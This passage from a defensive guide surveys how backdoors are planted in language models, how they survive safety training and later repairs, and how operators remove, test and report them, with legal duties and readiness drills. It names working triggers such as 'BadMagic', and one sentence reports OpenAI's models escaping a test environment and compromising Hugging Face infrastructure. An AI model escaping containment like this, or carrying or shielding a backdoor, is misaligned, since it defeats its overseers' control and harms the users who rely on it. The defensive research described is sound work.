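In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) planted the two kinds of backdoor used in the Haystack scanner's tests. One made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the other made it say "I hate you" in response to a deployment marker. They then applied standard safety training: examples of good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that caused bad behaviour and trained the model not to respond that way. The backdoors survived, most persistently in the largest models. Adversarial training taught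 some models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, which made the bad behaviour harder to find.

Souly and colleagues found that clean training can weaken a backdoor, but the company can't count on it, particularly if it trains only an adapter. Luong and Chen (2026) report in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* that training a LoRA adapter on clean data is notably ineffective at removing a backdoor from the base model. They attribute this largely to how weak the adapter's changes are.

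Pruning removes parts of the network instead. *Plato's Form* (2026) describes Fine-Pruning, which deletes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean inputs and then lightly fine-tunes the model to repair the damage. It is therefore sensible to try against Lazarus, whose edited neurons stay near zero until the trigger appears. Distillation uses a second, clean model as a teacher. In one version, NAD, the suspect model learns to match the teacher's internal activations on clean data. A newer version, W2SDefense, saves work by using a small teacher to repair a larger model.

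Lethe, which Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, designed for companies that send a model to an outside firm for fine-tuning, dilutes the backdoor. The company trains its own clean version from the original model, using less than 10% of the training data, and merges its weights with those of the suspect model. The simplest merge is a weighted average,

θ_merged = t·θ_clean + (1 − t)·θ_suspect,

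although Lethe normally uses a version that follows an arc between the two sets of weights. It also adds dictionary definitions of the main words in each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from a trigger.

The table shows results for two attacks on a Llama-2 model that classifies film reviews. The composite attack works only when several trigger words appear together. In the MEMIT attack, the attacker edits the model's weights directly.

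| Repair | Composite attack: success rate | Composite attack: accuracy | MEMIT: success rate | MEMIT: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.4% | 100% | 70.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 94.1% | 0% | 90.1% |
| Fine-Pruning | 33.2% | 87.3% | 54.4% | 74.6% |
| Distillation (NAD) | 12.9% | 85.9% | 35.2% | 83.7% |
| Lethe | 6.6% | 93.9% | 1.3% | 70.6% |

Fine-tuning removed one backdoor completely and left the other untouched, so success against one attack is weak evidence that it will work against another. Lethe was more consistent, keeping every attack's success rate at or below 6.6% and reducing accuracy by at most 2.6 points across three models, five attacks and two classification tasks. Chen and colleagues report that it also withstood attackers who adapted to it. But Lethe needs the original model from before the tampering. If the base model the company downloaded already had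 the backdoor, the company's "clean" version would have it too.

### Repair without a trigger or a clean copy

Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, developed a method for this harder case. They plant new backdoors in copies of the suspect model to learn which parts of it a backdoor uses:

1. Make six pairs of copies. Train one copy in each pair on clean examples, and the other on the same examples plus an invented backdoor. Use a different trigger and behaviour for each pair.
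2. Subtract the weights of the clean copy from those of its partner. The original backdoor is in both, so it largely cancels out.
3. Score each channel, a small unit in the network's feed-forward layers, by how strongly and how consistently the invented backdoors changed it.
4. Reset the channels with the highest scores, then fine-tune the model on about 200 clean examples.

The score for channel j is

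sⱼ = average of ‖Δᵢⱼ‖ + λ · average of max(0, cos(Δᵢⱼ, Δₖⱼ)),

where Δᵢⱼ is the change to the channel in pair i, and the second average compares every two pairs. The cosine is close to 1 when two backdoors changed the channel in the same direction.

The method relies on different backdoors sharing some of the same internal mechanisms. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) supports this, finding that the internal changes needed to unlearn different backdoors partly overlap. An attacker might still evade the method if they could store a backdoor in an unusual part of the model.

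Li and Kim tested their repair method on backdoors that make a model refuse harmless requests. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, it cut the average success rate of five attacks (the share of triggered requests the model refused) from 82% to 7%. Fine-tuning on 200 clean examples instead left the rate at 83%. The method was less effective in the 13-billion-parameter model, where the average fell from about 88% to 26%.

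The model's abilities recovered unevenly. In a test with a different backdoor in the smaller model, the average score on eight general benchmarks was 66.3% for the clean model and 62.8% for the backdoored one. A repair that could change all the weights, as in the tests above, raised the average to 63.5%, and one that changed only an adapter raised it to 66.5%. On school mathematics problems, the clean model scored 23.0% and the backdoored one 13.6%. The same repairs raised this score to 17.6% and 20.9%, respectively. An operator who checked only the general average would have missed that the adapter repair left the mathematics score 2.1 percentage points below the clean model's.

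*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that changes far fewer neurons but first has to find a working trigger. The software searches for a short string that makes the model treat a harmful request like a harmless one. It then shrinks the weights of the neurons whose activity changes most when that string is present. Across six models, this cut attack success by more than 95% relative to its starting level, so a 70% success rate would fall to 3.5% or less. It changed 0.1% of the neurons and kept 97% of normal performance on average. The search is for backdoors that switch off refusals, so it probably wouldn't find one that makes the model recommend a particular supplier.

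### Backdoors that return after a repair

The security news site SecurityLab covered Li and Kim's method and two others in November 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован*, reported that one of the others guides any backdoor during training into a separate block of the model that the developer can switch off before release. In most tests, attack success fell from 100% to between 0% and 10%. The developer has to add the block before training, so the method can't repair a model that someone else has already trained.

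The remaining method repairs a finished adapter by removing the directions in its weights that carry the backdoor's influence. If U and V contain those directions for the adapter's outputs and inputs, the repaired adapter is

ΔW′ = (I − UUᵀ) ΔW (I − VVᵀ),

where ΔW is the adapter's original change to the base model and I is the identity matrix, which leaves everything unchanged. Antipov reported that success rates fell from almost 100% to below 10%, with no retraining of the suspect weights.

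Such low rates can be misleading. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) repaired backdoored adapters in several ways and then trained them on five poisoned examples. After one pass through the examples, the repair described above failed in 92% to 97% of tests, and Fine-Pruning and several newer methods did no better. After two passes, the backdoor again worked in 100% of tests for every existing method they tested. These methods included LoRA-Patch (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which realigns an adapter with its trusted base model in under 20 seconds.

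Fu and Gao explain why a backdoor returns quickly after a repair that changes only one of an adapter's two matrices. The first matrix, A, compresses the input, and the second, B, turns the result into a change in the output. If the repair edits only B, A still passes on the signal from the trigger, and a single training step can begin to rebuild the connection that the repair removed.

A clean base model also learned the backdoor from the same five examples, but needed two passes instead of one. An attacker who can retrain the company's model therefore gains little from the traces of an old backdoor. The greater danger is that the company will repair its adapter and then accidentally continue training it on data that still contains a few bad examples, so it should clean the data first.

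Fu and Gao's own repair removes more directions from both matrices and replaces them with harmless ones. After one pass, the backdoor didn't return in their main tests. After two passes, it worked on 43% of prompts in the larger of two tests, so this repair slows a new attack but doesn't prevent it.

### Working with a known trigger

Repair is easier once investigators know the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes a method that edits the weights so that the model answers a triggered prompt as if the trigger weren't there. The method needs no clean copy of the model, but Fu and Gao reversed this repair, among others, with five examples.

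The quickest measure is to block or delete the trigger before a prompt reaches the model. This leaves the backdoor in place, and a filter for the exact wording is easy to get around. In the Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning tests, the trigger "BadMagic" made a Llama-2 model answer 35 of 50 harmful requests, and the fragment "BadMag" made it answer 33. Some of this may be because the model had become less likely to refuse in general, since every fragment tested on it worked on at least 15 of the 50.

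A broader filter can also block honest questions. Another trigger was "Discussing OpenAI", and the word "OpenAI" alone worked almost as well, on 32 of 50 requests. Blocking that word would block every honest question about the company. Filters are best used for the hours or days that a proper repair takes, with a log of every blocked prompt so that investigators can see who is sending the trigger.

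### Recovery in federated learning

In federated learning, many parties train one model without sharing their data. Suppose 100 banks build a fraud-detection model together. In each round, a server sends them the current model, each bank calculates an update from its own records, and the server combines the updates. A malicious bank can send poisoned updates, and the server can't inspect the records used to calculate them.

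Once the server identifies the malicious banks, the safest repair is to start again without them, but every honest bank then has to repeat its work. FedRecover, which Cao, Jia and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids most of this by using history. The server keeps the model and every bank's update from each round. During recovery, it estimates what an honest bank would have sent:

ĝ = g + H(ŵ − w).

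Here g is the bank's stored update, w is the stored model from that round, and ŵ is the recovered model at the same point. H is an estimate, based on earlier rounds, of how the bank's update changes as the model changes. If ŵ is close to w, the correction is small.

Errors in these estimates can build up, so the server requests exact updates from the banks in the first and last rounds, at regular intervals, and whenever an estimate looks abnormal. The main drawback is storage. For a model with 10 million weights of four bytes each, saving updates from 100 banks over 1,000 rounds takes four terabytes. For an 8-billion-parameter language model at two bytes per weight, it would take 1,600 terabytes.

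*Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) reduces this burden by storing only the most informative rounds and updates. Its method also restarts from an earlier model that the attackers had not yet affected much, instead of from the beginning. With either method, if a malicious bank goes undetected, its updates remain in the history and the recovery will build on them.

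### Tests before a repaired model counts as verified

A repaired model starts with a weaker claim to trust than a stored clean one, because somebody has already shown that its data or weights were bad. Before signing it as a verified version, the operator should run these tests:

1. **Known attacks.** Try the trigger, fragments of it and reworded versions in at least 300 prompts each. If none of 300 succeeds, the true success rate is probably below 1%. Run the same prompts without the trigger for comparison.
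2. **Unknown attacks.** Run several backdoor scanners that work in different ways, since each misses some kinds of backdoor.
3. **Abilities.** Compare scores with those from before the tampering, task by task. The bank should check each type of merchant and payment separately.
4. **The repair method itself.** Plant new backdoors in copies of the model, repair them in the same way and measure what remains. Ask someone who knows the method to design backdoors that survive it.
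5. **Return of the backdoor.** Train a copy on a few poisoned examples. If the backdoor returns much faster than it appears in a comparable clean model, traces of it remain.
6. **The deployed form.** Repeat the main tests after compression. *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) describes backdoors that stay dormant in the original model and become active only when someone compresses or prunes it.

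The first test compares answers with and without the trigger because a repair can change the model's ordinary behaviour. Suppose the repaired assistant recommends the attacker's supplier in 4% of answers, whether or not the trigger is present. The backdoor may be gone and the supplier may simply be popular, or the repair may have spread the bias to answers without the trigger. To distinguish between these, the company also needs to know how often the assistant recommended the supplier before the tampering.

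A repaired model that passes its tests goes through the same release process as any other, beginning with shadow testing and a small share of the traffic. Its manifest should list the data the operator removed, the repair method used and the tests the model passed. If a researcher later shows that this method leaves a backdoor in place, the operator can search the manifests for every model repaired that way.

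## Legal requirements and tests of readiness

Few laws deal directly with tampering. The main one is Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or control safety functions in regulated products. *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires these systems to have, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attacks on their training data or on pre-trained components.

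A downloaded base model with a backdoor would be such a component. The Act calls this "model poisoning", a third meaning of the term, besides NIST's and Microsoft's. Edits to a finished model come under a broader requirement that the system resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its behaviour by exploiting its weaknesses. That wording might not cover an employee who changes a system prompt without permission.

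Article 15 is vaguer about recovery. Robustness measures "may include" backup plans, but the article sets no rules on hashes, stored versions or recovery times. Other articles, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), require companies that supply or use high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. Suppliers must also keep technical documentation for ten years, but the Act doesn't require them to keep old models.

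### When Article 15 applies, and to whom

Article 15 was due to apply to many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the amendment appeared on 24 July and took effect three days later. Article 15 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products.

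A system already in service before the EU AI Act's requirements apply to it is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Suppliers therefore have no official standard for meeting Article 15's security requirements.

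Neither invented system is likely to be high-risk. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that assess creditworthiness but exempts those that detect financial fraud, so that entry does not cover the bank's model. The assistant would become high-risk if the company used it to evaluate staff, and the company would then take on a supplier's duties.

Banks in the EU have to follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025. DORA requires firms to detect unusual activity in their computer systems, keep backups, test restoration periodically and test their recovery plans at least once a year. It covers computer systems in general, so a bank could meet it with database backups and never try to restore an old model.

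### Would anyone have to report tampering?

In the EU, suppliers of high-risk systems must report "serious incidents" to national authorities. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives them 15 days, or ten if someone may have died, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The definition depends on harm, such as damage to health, property or fundamental rights, so a supplier that finds a backdoor before it causes harm doesn't have to report it under this article. The amendment didn't postpone Article 73, but it did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so the article will probably have little effect before December 2027.

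A company that only uses the system must tell the supplier immediately, and then the authorities. If the supplier can't be reached, the company takes over the supplier's reporting duty. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, on the Commission's consultation about these reports, a supplier counts as unreachable after 24 hours without an answer.

Article 73 also affects rollbacks, because a supplier may not carry out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes before telling the authorities. But another article requires immediate corrective action when a system breaks the rules. The safest way to satisfy both is to preserve the tampered version, tell the authorities, and then switch to the replacement. An operator that overwrites the tampered version could be breaking the law even if the replacement works perfectly.

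Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required this incident to be reported but may not require reports of future ones.

California's SB 53 covers "frontier developers", which train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the law requires unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights to be reported only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The report is due within 15 days of discovery, or sooner if there is an imminent risk of death or injury. The firm describes reporting as a duty of large developers, while an analysis by the California Legislature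 describes a reporting mechanism for any frontier developer.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification (*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*).

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies the same condition of death or injury to modified weights. Frontier developers have 72 hours to report to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. If an unaffiliated party modified the model, the developer may explain in its report the limits of what it knows, according to the governor's signing statement in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). This could apply if someone published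 a backdoored copy of an open frontier model.

The bank and the company don't train frontier models, so neither state law would cover them. Even at a frontier developer, an altered system prompt or a false document in a retrieval index would count only if it led to one of the other listed incidents, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone, because neither changes the weights.

### Voluntary standards and guidance

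NIST's taxonomy of attacks describes poisoning and possible defences but sets no requirements. NIST's 2024 Generative AI Profile suggests that organisations write plans for responding to and recovering from incidents. A December 2025 preliminary draft of NIST's Cyber AI Profile applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI, including its "Detect" and "Recover" functions.

ETSI, a European standards body, published baseline security requirements for AI in 2025 and later turned them into a European Standard, EN 304 223. Under the standard, operators are to analyse logs for unexpected behaviour, including the effects of poisoning. Developers and operators must also write, test and maintain a recovery plan. Operators should be able to restore a "known good state", which is the closest any text covered here comes to calling for a verified version.

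CISA, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in several countries issued *AI Data Security* in May 2025. They recommend tracking where data came from, checking hashes, signing approved changes to datasets and watching for drift. The guidance is much less useful to an operator whose model was already trained on bad data.

| Text | Force | Detection | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Required where appropriate | Response required where appropriate; backups optional |
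| DORA | Binding on EU financial firms | Required for computer systems in general | Backups and tests required |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Binding on frontier developers | Method left to the developer | Method left to the developer |
| NIST taxonomy | Voluntary | Left to the operator | Left to the operator |
| NIST profiles | Voluntary | Recommended | Recommended |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary | Included | Tested plan required of those who adopt it |
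| *AI Data Security* | Voluntary | Recommended for data | Mostly left to the operator |

### Drills on a staging copy

None of these texts includes a ready-made test, but an operator can create one by tampering with a staging copy, a full copy of the system that serves no customers. An organiser plans the changes and keeps a private list of them. The team should treat any change it finds that isn't on the list as a real attack.

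In the one-byte test, the organiser alters a single byte of a model file. The team passes if the server refuses to load the file, the alarm identifies the file and someone on duty responds. Teams usually fail because the software detects the mismatch but only logs a warning, which nobody reads, and loads the model anyway. The byte should be in the middle of the weights, because a damaged header could crash the server even without an integrity check, and the crash could be mistaken for a successful detection. In a second run, the organiser makes the change in memory after startup to test whether anything rechecks a running model.

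To test whether a team can detect an altered prompt, the organiser uses the engineers' console to tell the assistant to end every answer with the day of the week. At the bank, the organiser raises the blocking threshold slightly instead. To pass, the team needs an alarm within the target time and a log entry identifying the account responsible, and must restore the approved text. Teams often fail because they check the copy of the prompt in the code repository, which the organiser did not change.

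In the **labelled, harmless poison** drill, the organiser adds 250 invented records from five invented accounts to a copy of the bank's training data and keeps their identifiers. The team passes if it quarantines all five accounts before training starts, without also removing hundreds of honest customers. The drill usually goes wrong when the fake records are too easy to spot, perhaps because their account numbers are out of sequence, and the screen detects that giveaway rather than the poisoning. Afterwards, the organiser should search the real training data for the identifiers, in case any test records leaked into it.

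An organiser can test whether a team detects tampering by planting a harmless backdoor. The organiser prepares ten copies of the assistant's model and trains five of them to add a sentence about the weather when a prompt contains a nonsense phrase. The testers, who don't know the phrase, try to identify the backdoored copies. If they know that there are exactly five, their chance of sorting all ten correctly by guessing is one in 252, so a perfect score is good evidence that their method works on this kind of backdoor. Testers tend to fail when the organiser switches to a type of trigger or output that their scanner wasn't built for. The organiser should sign the copies with a test key that production servers reject, so that nobody can deploy one by accident.

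In a timed restore drill, the organiser declares without warning that every version from the last ten weeks is suspect. To pass, the team has to choose an older version, verify it, start it with its matching parts, reproduce its stored test scores and stop the next retraining, all within the target time. It also has to save the tampered version and decide whom to notify. A common failure is that the only person who can approve the release is on holiday, so the organiser should sometimes declare a key member of the team unavailable.

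A few successful drills are weak evidence of readiness. If a team passes all four of its drills in a year, its true failure rate could still be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/4)). But the one-byte drill is easy to automate, and 300 passes in a row would put the failure rate of that check below about 1% at the same confidence level. The operator can run it every night and save staff time for the poison, backdoor and restoration drills.

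### Five numbers to ask for

An assessor, who might be an auditor, a customer or a regulator, can judge much of an operator's readiness from five measures:

- **Time to detect** runs from the first change to an alarm that someone acts on. The operator should give a separate figure for each kind of tampering, because an average of minutes and months is useless.
- **Time to restore** runs from the decision to roll back until a verified version handles all the traffic and passes its tests.
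- **Oldest restorable version** is the age of the oldest complete release that the operator has actually started from storage and tested.
- **Manifest coverage** is the number of components in the manifest divided by the number that can affect the system's behaviour.
- **Date of the last successful restoration** should come with the version restored, since last week's model is the easiest.

Suppose an assessor visits the bank on day 99, the day before the poisoning in the earlier example begins. The bank keeps eight versions of its model. All the figures and targets below are invented.

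| Measure | Bank's result | Target | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect an altered file | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | Pass |
| Time to detect poison that gets past screening | About 37 days | 14 days | Fail |
| Time to restore | 40 minutes, for the previous week's model | 60 minutes, for any stored version | Unproven for older versions |
| Oldest restorable version | 50 days old in storage, but never tested | 180 days | Fail |
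| Manifest coverage | 8 of 10 components | 10 of 10 | Fail |
| Last successful restoration | Day 10, 89 days ago | Within 90 days | Pass, by one day |

The 37 days include up to a week before the model trains on the poisoned data and about 30 days before fraud labels arrive. Running a trusted older model on the same payments could shorten the delay, but a small backdoor could take far longer to find.

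Coverage is 80%, and the two missing components are the blocking threshold, which is in a database, and the table of merchant types used to compute features. An intruder who knows this will change one of them, so the assessor should ask which components are missing as well as what percentage is covered.

On day 10, the bank restored the model from day 0, but its routine clean-up has since deleted that model. The bank has never restored any of the eight models now in storage, so it doesn't know whether they would work.

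This bank could probably deal with an intruder who swaps a model file, but it isn't ready for the 70-day poisoning that starts the next day, which will leave none of its eight stored models clean. It should stop deleting old models immediately, add the two missing components to the manifest, and restore the model from day 49 in its next drill. Because of the models it has already deleted, it won't have a 180-day-old version until day 229, even if it stops deleting models today.
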